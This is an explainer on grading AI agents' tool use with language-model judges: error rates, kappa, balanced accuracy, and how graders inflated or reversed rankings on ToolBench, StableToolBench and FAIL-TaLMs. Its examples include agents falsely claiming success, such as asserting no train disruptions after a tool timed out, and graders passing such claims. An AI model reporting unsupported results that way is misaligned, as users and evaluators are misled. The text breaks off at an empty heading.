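# Pass-rate grading of AI agents by majority vote of language models, and how far it can be trusted

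## How pass-rate grading works and how grading errors change the score

Pass-rate grading uses a language model to measure how often an AI agent succeeds at its tasks. An agent here is a language model that takes several steps and uses tools, such as a search engine, a timetable service or a database, to carry out a user's task. A second language model, the grader (called a "judge" or "evaluator" in many papers), reads the agent's answer and returns a verdict of pass or fail. The agent's pass rate is the share of tasks whose final verdict is pass.

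Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that pass rates are used in release decisions and in experiments on which changes to a model help. But every pass rate depends on both how often the agent succeeds and how often the grader errs, and the grader's errors can easily have the larger effect.

### One task from request to score

The task below is invented, but the procedure comes from *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) with 1,749 requests and 906 real web tools.

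A user writes: "I have to be in Mechelen by 10:00 on Friday. Which train should I take from Ghent, and are there any disruptions on the line?" The agent calls a timetable tool, which returns two suitable trains, one arriving at 09:21 and one leaving at 08:54 and arriving at 09:51. It then calls a disruption tool, which times out and returns only an error. In its final answer, the agent tells the user to take the 08:54, which arrives at 09:51, and says there are no disruptions.

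A careful human reviewer would fail that answer. Its first half is right, but the second half is unsupported because the agent never received any disruption data.

A program puts the user's request, the agent's answer and the tools' outputs into one prompt. Treviño and colleagues instruct their grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to "determine if the instruction was completed or not" and to begin its reply with "Pass" or "Fail", so that a program can extract the verdict. They collect five verdicts on each answer because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs. Suppose two runs detect the timeout and return "Fail", while the other three miss it and return "Pass". The majority is "Pass", so the task counts as a success, with the same weight as a task that passed all five times.

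The program repeats this for every task. If a majority votes to pass 124 of 200 tasks, the agent's pass rate is 62%. Those 124 passes include the train answer, which was passed by mistake, but the pass rate doesn't show the error.

### Why not check the answer exactly?

Exact checks work well for some tasks, such as writing software. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, runs a project's own tests on the agent's code. Where a task changes stored data, a program can inspect the database afterwards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The agent could send that message without having made the booking, so the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Benchmarks that check a database usually compare its final state and ignore the order of the tool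 calls because, as *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains, different sequences of calls can satisfy the same request.

None of this works for the train question, because answering it changes no database. A string match on "08:54" would fail an agent that recommended the earlier train, which also gets the user there on time, and the timetable may be different next month. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, faced the same problem with more than 16,000 live web interfaces. They judged it infeasible to write down one correct path per task, because the interfaces' outputs changed over time and each request had an unlimited number of valid solutions.

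Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, point out that rule-based checks for smartphone agents need separate engineering for every task. Rule-based checks can also score a task wrongly. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

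A language-model grader can read free text, accept an unexpected but valid solution, and handle any task that can be described in words. But according to Anthropic, its verdicts vary between runs, it costs more than code, and someone has to calibrate it against human reviewers. Some methods combine database checks with language models. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* checks a final state but has a language model infer what the database would contain, which removes the need for a working database but reintroduces model errors. *OfficePrism* (2026) runs a real database comparison alongside a language-model grader.

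### What varies between grading systems

The biggest difference is probably in what the grader gets to see. A grader that sees only the final answer can't discover the timeout in the train example, however capable it is. Treviño and colleagues supply the tool outputs. The grading prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) includes the whole trace, meaning the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and tool outputs. Wang and colleagues found that, for smartphone agents, giving the grader 48 screenshots from across the run instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model behind the grader. But when they held the total number of pixels fixed and spread it over 192 tiny screenshots, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points.

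A trace also contains the agent's account of how the task went, which may mislead the grader. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) therefore compares graders that see the full trace, graders that see all of it except the closing message, and graders that see only the user's requests and the tool outputs.

Some systems give the grader a reference answer, which is a known correct answer or a checklist to compare against. This makes grading easier but doesn't settle every case. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 grader designs that differed in prompt detail, amount of reasoning and underlying model. Every design received the question, the answer to be graded and the verified correct answer. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of 600 items, but on 47 items, about 8%, fewer than 90% of the designs agreed. These items were single answers to questions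 with a known solution, so agents' longer and messier work would probably produce more disagreement.

Grading schemes also differ in how they handle doubtful cases. Qin and colleagues allow three labels, pass, fail and unsure, and use "unsure" when the answer's content does not show whether the agent solved the task. Treviño and colleagues allow only pass and fail, so every doubtful case has to be graded as one or the other. A missing verdict raises a similar problem, and *OfficePrism* counts it as a failure.

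Finally, the votes can come from one model or from several. Treviño and colleagues take five votes from GPT-4o, and Qin and colleagues take at least four from ChatGPT. Repeated votes from one model even out its randomness but don't correct a mistake it makes every time. A panel combines votes from different models. Because grading systems differ in so many ways, a 62% pass rate from one does not measure the same thing as a 62% pass rate from another.

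### Agreement, and what it can hide

To find out how good a grader is, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. For example, human reviewers might judge 90 of 100 answers successful and 10 failed.

| | Human label: success | Human label: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 88 | 7 |
| Grader fails | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 90 | 10 |

The grader passed 7 failed answers (false passes) and failed 2 successful ones (false fails). Agreement, the share of answers on which the grader and humans match, is (88 + 3) / 100, or 91%.

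The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly successful answers that the grader passes, here 88/90, or 0.98. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of truly failed answers that it fails, here 3/10, or 0.30. The grader misses seven of the ten failures, but its agreement is still 91% because only 10 of the 100 answers are failures. A grader that passed every answer would reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for this by accounting for the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the grader passes 95% of answers and the humans pass 90%. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both pass an answer 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90) and both fail it 0.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.10), so they would agree 86% of the time by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86)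 = 0.36. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is what the grader that passes everything gets.

Kappa is a better warning than agreement, but it too depends on how many of the answers were good. Here is the same grader, with the same TPR and TNR, on three different samples:

| Truly successful answers | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.36 |
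| 99% | 97% | 0.16 |

The grader is the same in all three rows. Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, object to kappa on these grounds. They also object that it measures whether two raters are consistent with each other, when the aim is to test one of them against the truth. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which is 0.64 for this grader in every row.

The choice between accuracy and balanced accuracy can decide which grader a team adopts. In one case, two graders looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The first had 90% accuracy and caught 57% of the violations, while the second had 85% accuracy and caught 76%. The first grader scores higher on accuracy, but the second scores higher on balanced accuracy. In a simulation of 100,000 choices among three graders, balanced accuracy identified the best grader for ranking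 models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation drew the graders' error rates at random, so the size of that advantage may not carry over to real graders. Collecting a balanced sample also avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues did this with 931 traces, of which 52.8% were successes, so the two measures give nearly the same result.

### From true success rate to reported pass rate

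TPR and TNR are enough to work out what a grader does to a score. Let g be the agent's true success rate. A share g of its answers are successes, and the grader passes a fraction TPR of those. The remaining share, 1 − g, are failures, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction 1 − TNR of those. The reported figure is the sum:

**observed pass rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)**

For the table of 100 answers, the formula gives 0.88 + 0.07 = 0.95, which matches the 95 answers the grader passed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and invert it to correct a score. When a system takes several votes, TPR and TNR describe the majority verdict.

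A lenient grader might have a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, close to the values that *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports for graders of feedback on student programs.

| True success rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 37.5% | 85.5% |
| 60% | 57.6% | 30.0% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 0% | 96.0% |

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 87.6%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 85.5%, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.1. An agent that never succeeds would still score 75%.

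Rearranging the formula shows where the gap went:

observed pass rate = (1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1)

The first term is the minimum score, which every agent gets regardless of its performance. The factor that multiplies g, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 0.21 here, so each point of real improvement adds about a fifth of a point to the score. Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy on this basis, since it is Youden's J rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

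The shrinkage also makes real differences harder to tell from luck. A common threshold for taking a difference seriously is twice its standard error. If two agents have true pass rates of 60% and 50% and their results are independent, the measured gap reaches that threshold with about 200 tasks per agent under a perfect grader, but takes about 2,100 under the lenient grader.

Lee and colleagues show that grading errors can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on its true pass rate, g. The raw score overstates g when g is below (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR) and understates it above that point. For a grader with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70, that point is 75%. For the lenient grader it is 94.9%, so in practice nearly every agent would look better than it is.

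### When the better agent still comes out ahead

People often trust the ranking even when they accept that the scores are off, and they are right to if TPR and TNR are the same for both agents. The floor then cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the reported gap equals J times the true gap. As long as J is above zero, the better agent scores higher, given enough tasks. Collot and colleagues assume in their analysis that TPR and TNR are the same across agents, and they warn that this assumption fails if a grader favours answers from models related to itself.

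The guarantee no longer holds when the grader's rates differ between agents. In the example with true rates of 60% and 50%, the weaker agent might write more convincing wrong answers, so that the grader's TNR is 0.20 on its work and 0.25 on the stronger agent's. The weaker agent's score is then 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.80, or 88.0%, while the stronger agent's stays at 87.6%. The five-point difference in TNR puts the weaker agent ahead even though its true rate is ten points lower. The stronger agent can still score higher if the true gap is wide enough, but readers can't tell from the two pass rates alone whether the ranking is correct.

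Even a good grader can make a real improvement look like a decline. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a product update raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%. The grader's true positive rate is 0.90 on the old version and 0.87 on the new one, while its true negative rate stays at 0.95. As a result, the measured success rate falls by 0.25 points. Running more tasks would only make a team more confident that the update lowered the success rate.

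Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found real data in which grading reversed the order of two models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. The grader Mistral Large passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. It passed 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 99% of Qwen's (TPRs of 0.75 and 0.99). A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Qwen higher.

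The graders had a harder task than in most set-ups. They saw each model's reasoning without the final letter and had to judge whether that reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, so some of the false fails may be answers with a correct letter but thin reasoning. The test also used exam questions, not agent tasks. Both graders did much better on the mathematics questions, but Mistral Large's grades still put Qwen 4.6 points ahead there when the two models were practically tied, at 73.8% and 73.5%.

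## ToolEval and its repairs: grading tool use on ToolBench

Qin and colleagues built ToolEval in 2023 to grade agents on ToolBench, their benchmark of live web tools. Later work on tool use followed its approach, but within a year two other research groups found that ToolEval gave many passes for reasons unrelated to solving the user's problem, and each group proposed a repair.

Part of the trouble comes from how the tasks were written. Qin and colleagues gave ChatGPT the documentation of a few tools and asked it to write requests that would need them. One example request in their prompt asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston. The prompt also told ChatGPT to make up details such as addresses and locations. Some of the resulting requests were impossible to fulfill, for example because they contained an invalid email address or because none of the tools provided was relevant.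 The test set has 1,100 requests, and ToolEval needed rules for grading the impossible ones.

### The rules of 2023

An agent on ToolBench ends each task either by giving a final answer or by formally giving up. The grader is ChatGPT, in the version called GPT-3.5 Turbo. It has to consider whether the request is solvable, meaning that at least one of the tools provided could help, and then apply these rules:

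| Request | How the agent ended | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Final answer | The answer completely resolves the request | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | The agent tried every tool and got no valid information, and its answer is a refusal or doesn't resolve the request | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | The tools returned valid information, but the answer is incomplete or a refusal | Fail |
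| Solvable | Final answer | The answer doesn't show whether the request is resolved | Unsure |
| Solvable | Gave up | The agent tried every tool extensively and got nothing helpful | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave up | The agent tried only a few tools, or received valid information | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The answer resolves the request after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The answer is a refusal | Pass |
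| Unsolvable | Final answer | The agent made up a success | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Gave up | Any | Pass |

Six of the ten rows end in a pass, but only two of those six require the agent to give the user what they asked for. If both tools in the train example had timed out and the agent had replied that it couldn't help because the tools were unavailable, ToolEval would have counted that as a pass.

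There is a reasonable case for counting justified refusals as passes, since an agent can't fetch data from a dead server and an honest refusal is much better than an invented answer. But the pass rate then mixes requests the agent fulfilled with requests it sensibly declined, so anyone who reads 65% as "solved 65% of the requests" will be wrong by an unknown amount.

The rules also reward persistence. An agent that tries every tool without fulfilling the request passes, while one that gives up after two tools fails. One of Qin and colleagues' main findings was that agents pass more often when they can abandon a line of attempts and go back to try another (which the papers call DFSDT or DFS) than when they follow a single line (ReACT or CoT). Backtracking raised ChatGPT's pass rate from 40.2% to 64.8% and GPT-4's from 57.2% to 71.1%. ToolLLaMA, a small open model that they had trained on ToolBench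 data, gained the most, rising from 29.0% to 66.7%. Under these rules, some of these gains could appear even if backtracking fulfilled no additional requests.

With ToolEval's minimum of four votes per answer, the votes can split two to two, and the paper gives no rule for ties. If the grader passes a particular answer half the time and the votes are independent, four votes will tie in 37.5% of cases. For an answer it passes 90% of the time, the figure is about 5%. The official command in OpenBMB's *ToolBench* (2023), the project's code repository, specifies seven gradings per answer. An odd number prevents ties when every vote is pass or fail, but the grader can also vote unsure, so seven votes can still split into three passes, three fails and one unsure.

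Qin and colleagues compared ToolEval with human reviewers on the answers of three agents, using 300 requests for each, and found 87.1% agreement. This check was larger than any later one on the benchmark, but they report a single figure for all three agents, without separate rates for successes and failures. ToolEval passed between 65% and 71% of these agents' answers in the main results. If the reviewers passed a similar share, a grader that approved everything would have reached about two-thirds agreement. The reviewers presumably worked from the same rules as the grader, in which case the 87.1% measures how well ChatGPT applied those rules and doesn't show whether a refusal ought to pass.

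### The same 200 tasks, solvable or not

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce ToolBench's results and got lower scores for all four agents they tested. ToolLLaMA with backtracking fell from 57% to 34% on one subset. Many of the tools had stopped working. Only 44.4% of the 16,464 interfaces still returned a successful call, although a little under half of the failures came from faults in the locally processed documentation rather than the services.

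To test the grading, they ran a ChatGPT agent on the same 200 single-tool requests three times with each of the two methods, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade every run under ToolEval.

| Run | Tasks judged solvable | Tasks judged unsolvable | Tasks unsure | Answers judged solved | Answers unsure | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line, 1 | 168 | 23 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 33.0% |
| Single line, 2 | 165 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 31.5% |
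| Single line, 3 | 151 | 40 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 37.5% |
| Backtracking, 1 | 116 | 68 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 50.5% |
| Backtracking, 2 | 122 | 59 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 46.5% |
| Backtracking, 3 | 132 | 54 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 55.0% |

In the first run the grader judged 19 answers solved, yet the pass rate was 33%, or 66 tasks. Guo and colleagues trace the other passes to ToolEval's scoring rules. ToolEval passes any task the grader calls unsolvable, whatever the agent answered. If the grader is unsure whether a solvable task was solved, ToolEval picks pass or fail at random. It does the same if the grader is unsure whether the task is solvable, unless the grader judges the answer solved.

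The first backtracking run fits this account exactly. It had 17 solved answers, 68 unsolvable tasks and 32 unsure cases, and if half of the unsure cases passed, the total is 101, or 50.5%. The first single-line run doesn't fit. It had 19 solved answers, 23 unsolvable tasks and 20 unsure cases, so even if every unsure case passed, the total would be 62, four short of the published 66. Perhaps the counts and the pass rates summarise the repeated votes in different ways, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

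The automatic pass is also more lenient than the written rules of 2023, because a made-up success on an unsolvable task fails under those rules but passes under the procedure Guo and colleagues describe.

The table undercuts the finding about backtracking, at least on these 200 tasks. On average, backtracking raised the pass rate from 34.0% to 50.7%, a gain of 33 tasks. Nearly all of that gain came from an increase of 30 in the number of tasks the grader judged unsolvable. The number of answers judged solved rose only from 18.3 to 19.7.

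Since the requests and tools were the same each time, the solvability counts should have been the same too. A noisy grader would produce some scatter, but the counts for the two methods don't overlap (151 to 168 against 116 to 132), so something about the agents' runs probably influenced the verdict. The grader may have treated a long series of failed tool calls as evidence that the task was impossible, though Guo and colleagues did not test this. Whatever the cause, the grader's errors differed between the two methods, and such a difference can make a pass rate rank agents wrongly.

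### Removing the free passes

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, raised a related objection while building an agent that chooses its own tools from ToolBench's full collection. They write ToolEval's pass rate as

**(unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)**

and replace it with

**solved / (solved + unsolved)**

Suppose the grader labels 30 of 100 tasks unsolvable, 20 solved and 50 unsolved. The old formula gives a pass rate of (30 + 20) / 100, or 50%, and would give 30% even if the agent had solved nothing. The new formula gives 20 / 70, or 28.6%.

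The problem gets worse when agents pick their own tools, because the old procedure asks whether the request is solvable with the tools the agent selected. An agent can therefore pass by selecting irrelevant tools, since the request can't be solved with them. Du and colleagues tested the extreme case by choosing tools at random for each request. GPT-4, acting as the grader, labelled nearly every request unsolvable, and the pass rate was 99.0%, compared with 71.1% for the best agent in the 2023 paper.

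To fix this, they reviewed all the requests by hand and kept only those that some tool in the collection could resolve. They removed requests with missing information or fake parameters, requests that named a specific interface, and requests too broad to evaluate. This left 632 of the 1,100 requests. Each remaining task counts as solved or unsolved, regardless of which tools the agent picked. In the invented example, if the 30 tasks were impossible and the reviewers removed them, the score is 28.6%. If the tasks only looked impossible because the agent had picked the wrong tools, they stay in as unsolved and the score is 20%.

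The change affects one of the conclusions from 2023. Qin and colleagues found that ToolLLaMA scored slightly higher when a search model chose its tools (67.3%) than when it received the tools for which the request had been written (66.7%). They took this as a sign that the search model was finding better tools, but worse tools can also raise the score under ToolEval's formula. In Du and colleagues' regraded comparison, ToolLLaMA scored lower with the searched tools (22.9%) than with the supplied ones (25.6%). Both gaps are small, so the safest conclusion is that the original result is no longer evidence of the search model's advantage.

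Guo and colleagues repaired the task list with models instead of people. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 whether each request was solvable and kept 765 of the 1,100. The paper says "more than two" models had to agree, which would mean all three, but the project's repository, THUNLP-MT's *StableToolBench* (2024), describes a majority vote. The filter removed far more of the requests that needed several tools than of those that needed one. In one multi-tool group, 106 of 200 remained, compared with 163 of 200 in the single-tool group from the six runs above.

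This list contains mistakes. On a sample of 100 tasks, the three models matched human judgments of solvability 71% to 82% of the time, and Guo and colleagues don't give a figure for the combined vote. Still, even an imperfect fixed list has a big advantage over judging solvability afresh in each run. An impossible task left on the list by mistake lowers every agent's score equally, whereas under the old procedure different agents got different numbers of unearned passes.

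The 765 tasks still needed working tools, so Guo and colleagues stored past tool responses and reused them. Where neither a stored response nor a live tool was available, GPT-4 Turbo made up a plausible response from the tool's documentation. Disabling half of the working tools then hardly changed the scores. GPT-4 Turbo with backtracking scored 73.2% with none disabled and 74.2% with half disabled. However, an agent may now pass by correctly reporting a temperature that GPT-4 Turbo invented. This is acceptable for measuring whether agents can use tools, but a pass is weak evidence that a user would have received true information.

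Real users sometimes make impossible requests, and a good agent should notice and say so. Both repaired benchmarks drop these requests, so they no longer measure this ability. ToolEval gave agents credit for it, but clumsily counted it in the same total as solved requests. A separate score would have kept the information without inflating the pass rate.

Guo and colleagues call their new metric the solvable pass rate. GPT-4 Turbo labels each answer three times as solved, unsolved or unsure, and the scores are averaged instead of put to a majority vote. According to the paper, "solved" earns 1 point, "unsolved" 0.5 and "unsure" 0. The last two values are almost certainly swapped, because as printed they would give 50% to an agent whose every answer was clearly wrong. In the later *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also report a score of exactly 0 for one agent on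 one group of tasks, which under the printed values would require the grader to have been unsure about every answer.

### How much better is a stronger grader?

The 2024 repairs fixed the task list and replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the grader. The evidence that GPT-4 improved the grading is more mixed than the papers suggest.

Guo and colleagues had three people label a sample of each kind of judgment and compared the models with them:

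| Judgment | Sample | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task solvable? | 100 | 65% | 80% |
| Does the answer solve it? | 50 | 68% | 74% |
| Which of two answers is better? | 50 | 56% | 78% |

The middle row is the one that matters for a pass rate, and there GPT-4 gave 37 correct verdicts to GPT-3.5's 34. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-4 "significantly outperforms" GPT-3.5 on answers as well as on comparisons, but a difference of three answers can't support the claim about answers. Even in the most favourable case, where the two graders disagreed on exactly those three answers and GPT-4 was right each time, the result would be no more unusual than three coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in four. The evidence for GPT-4 is much stronger for judging solvability and for comparing two answers. GPT-4, which replaced GPT-3.5 as the grader, still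 judged only 74% of answers correctly.

Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that on their own agent's answers to single-tool requests, GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators 96.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 73.9%. These percentages correspond to 111 and 85 of the 115 tasks left in that group after the hand review.

The two studies roughly agree about GPT-3.5 (68% and 73.9%) but differ by more than 22 points about GPT-4. Small samples can't explain that gap, since the 95% range is about 60% to 84% for the 50 answers and 91% to 99% for the 115. Lopsided data can't explain it either, because AnyTool passed only 52.2% of the tasks in this group, so a grader that approved everything would have scored about 50%.

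The hand review is probably the main reason the two accuracy figures differ. Du and colleagues had already removed requests that were vague or hard to evaluate, and they tested the graders on the rest, in one of the simpler groups of tasks and with a single agent. Guo and colleagues sampled from their experiments with several agents, on tasks that nobody had cleaned by hand, with a grader that could also answer "unsure". The versions of GPT-4 differed too. The published data aren't enough to separate these factors, but the 96.5% is best taken as GPT-4's accuracy on clear, single-tool requests, and 74% may be closer to its accuracy on messier tasks.

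After each AnyTool attempt, GPT-4 checks the solution, and if it finds the request unresolved, the agent tries again, on average 4.6 times per request. Since GPT-4 also does the final grading, each retry is another chance for it to pass a failed attempt by mistake. If the grader's true negative rate is 0.95 and its errors are independent, an agent that makes up to five failed attempts at a task, stopping as soon as the grader approves one, has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of a false pass.

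On the group that people checked, false passes can have added at most 3.5 points to AnyTool's score, because GPT-4 and the human evaluators disagreed on only four answers. Du and colleagues report no such check for the harder groups, where retrying helped most. On the 38 requests that combined tools from different categories, AnyTool scored 63.2% with retries and 15.8% without. Much of that gain may well be real, because each retry also searches for new tools, but the agents it was compared with couldn't consult GPT-4 before submitting.

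### A new version of the grader reverses the ranking

In June 2024 the StableToolBench team replaced its grader with a newer version of the same model, because the old one, according to THUNLP-MT, "may produce unstable evaluations". They did not run the agents again. They rescored answers from February, which makes this a useful natural experiment on what the grader contributes. These are the scores of the four OpenAI agents with backtracking:

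| Agent | GPT-4 Turbo preview as grader | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024, as grader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.2% | 60.6% | −12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 69.9% | 62.2% | −7.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 69.7% | 58.5% | −11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 68.1% | 63.0% | −5.1 |

Switching from the old grader to the new one moved the oldest GPT-3.5 agent from last place to first and put both GPT-4 agents, including the former leader GPT-4 Turbo, behind both GPT-3.5 agents. The stated uncertainty on these averages is about one point, but it comes from grading the same answers three times with the same model. It measures the grader's randomness and excludes any consistent bias, which here shifted one agent's score by 5 points and another's by almost 13.

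It isn't clear which ranking is right. The old grader was the same model as the agent it ranked first, but the data don't show whether that caused the ranking. When the new grader compared each agent's answers side by side with those of a common reference agent, GPT-4 Turbo still won more often (70.2%) than the oldest GPT-3.5 (64.7%). Human labels on a few hundred of these answers would show which ranking is right, but the paper has only 50, so the four agents are best treated as unranked.

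The advantage of backtracking held up better. On a fixed list of tasks, where unsolvable ones did not pass automatically, the new grader gave the oldest GPT-3.5 version 46.6% with a single line of attempts and 63.0% with backtracking. The 2023 conclusion that backtracking helps was therefore probably right for these agents in this environment, even though much of the original evidence may have come from faulty grading.

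### The trained grader, and the 2023 answers graded again

Both StableToolBench graders were commercial models that their owner could change or withdraw. In the 2025 MirrorAPI paper, Guo and colleagues therefore trained a small grader that anyone can download and keep fixed. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in 3,714 samples from ToolBench's training data as solved or unsolved, then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on those labels. The grader sees only the user's request and the final answer, and its score is called "final answer completeness".

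Two people labelled 77 of the samples, and the trained grader agreed with each of them on 68 (88.3%). The two people agreed with each other on 71 (92.2%), only three more, so the grader did well for such a small model. But 77 samples leave a wide margin of error, and the paper doesn't say whether they were kept out of the training data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the two people more often, at 97.2% and 91.2%, although those percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 77 and may come from a smaller sample.

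The grader's criteria are a bigger concern than its accuracy. The instructions for producing its training labels tell the labelling model, in capitals, "DO NOT BE TOO HARSH". They tell it to assume the answer's information is accurate, unless it contains a severe error that conflicts with common knowledge, and to check only that the answer makes a genuine attempt at every part of the request. The answer in the train example makes an unsupported claim about disruptions but addresses both parts of the question, so it should pass. An agent that honestly reported the timeout and apologised would risk a fail, since the instructions list refusals and apologies under "unsolved".

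This is close to the opposite of ToolEval, which passed many honest refusals and, at least under its written rules, failed made-up successes. The two metrics could easily rank a cautious agent and a reckless one in opposite orders. "Completeness" is a fair name for the new score, but a heading in the code repository mislabels it "Final-Answer-Correctness".

The same paper contains a more revealing exercise. Guo and colleagues took the agents' answers that the ToolBench team had released in 2023 and graded them again with GPT-4o, using the solvable pass rate:

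| Agent | Pass rate in 2023, graded by ChatGPT | Pass rate in 2025, graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, backtracking | 71.1% | 18.5% |
| ToolLLaMA, backtracking | 66.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4, single line | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| ToolLLaMA, single line | 29.0% | 8.4% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-4o being a much stricter grader, and note that many tools had failed while the agents were running. ToolEval also counted unsolvable tasks as successes, while the solvable pass rate excludes them, which must have contributed to the drop. The table doesn't separate these causes, and humans didn't check GPT-4o's verdicts on these particular answers, so 18.5% shouldn't be taken as GPT-4's true success rate.

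The relative ranking of the agents changed, although they say it stayed the same. ToolLLaMA with backtracking went from second place to a tie for last. In 2023 it appeared to come close to GPT-4, a headline result for a small open model. In the regraded answers, GPT-4 passes more than twice as often as ToolLLaMA with backtracking. Backtracking had seemed to add 38 points to ToolLLaMA's score, but it adds nothing after regrading.

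Newer agents also gained little from backtracking. In the 2025 version of the benchmark, where a trained model simulates all the tools, GPT-4o scored 32.0% with a single line of attempts and 30.9% with backtracking, a difference within the noise. Guo and colleagues suggest that backtracking helps less when fewer tools fail. If so, ToolBench scores in 2023 partly reflected how well agents coped with broken websites.

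All of these graders are now obsolete, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same answers. But a better grader wouldn't fix a flawed scoring rule. GPT-4, the stronger grader of its day, may have correctly judged that random tools couldn't solve the requests, but the formula counted those verdicts as passes, which produced the random-tools score of 99.0%.

The metrics remained in use in 2026. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists solvable pass rates for six methods dated January 2026 in *Tool Calling on StableToolBench I3-Inst*. The leader has 48.3% and the runner-up 41.0%. The I3-Inst group has 61 tasks, so the lead is four or five tasks. A second listing, *Tool Use on ToolBench standard evaluation*, gives plain pass rates for methods dated March 2026. The leader has 51.3%, and ToolLLM, the 2023 system built around ToolLLaMA, has 36.8%. Qin and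 colleagues had reported about 67% for ToolLLM, and Du and colleagues 22.9%, so a pass rate on ToolBench means little unless readers also know the grader, the formula and the task list.

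## FAIL-TaLMs: five votes from one grader, and what repeated voting fixes

Treviño and colleagues adopted the ToolBench pass rate in March 2025 for FAIL-TaLMs, the benchmark behind the train example, and simplified the grading. Their grader, GPT-4o, doesn't judge whether a request is solvable and can't answer "unsure", which removes two of the ways an agent could get an unearned pass on ToolBench. GPT-4o gives five verdicts and the majority decides, but repeated votes can't correct an error it makes every time.

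### The prompt and the pass rates

FAIL-TaLMs starts from 575 requests that come with all the information and tools an agent needs. Treviño and colleagues then made 599 requests with a detail missing, for example by cutting the city from a question about the weather, and 575 in which the agent lacks a necessary tool.

The grading prompt has GPT-4o judge only whether the answer completed the instruction. It doesn't define "completed", mention partial answers or refusals, or include a reference answer. GPT-4o must begin its reply with the verdict, so any explanation it writes comes afterward and can't influence the verdict.

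The main text describes a majority vote across five graders, while the appendix describes "up to 5 attempts". Stopping as soon as three verdicts agree would fit both descriptions and give the same result as collecting all five. If some replies contained no usable verdict, the remaining votes might tie, and a tie would count as a fail because the appendix requires a majority of passes.

| Agent | Everything supplied | Detail missing | Tool missing |
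|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 31% | 25% |
| Qwen 72B | 54% | 40% | 15% |
| Llama 405B | 53% | 25% | 24% |
| Llama 70B | 31% | 29% | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 28% | 14% | 11% |

In the middle column, agents could pass by guessing what the user meant. When a request about stock performance didn't name a company, for example, they sometimes assumed the user meant the S&P 500 index. Of GPT-4o's 36 points in that column, 33 came from requests for which it had declared that it had all the information it needed. An agent that sensibly asked which company the user meant would probably fail, because it wouldn't have completed the instruction.

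### What 79 matching verdicts out of 95 can support

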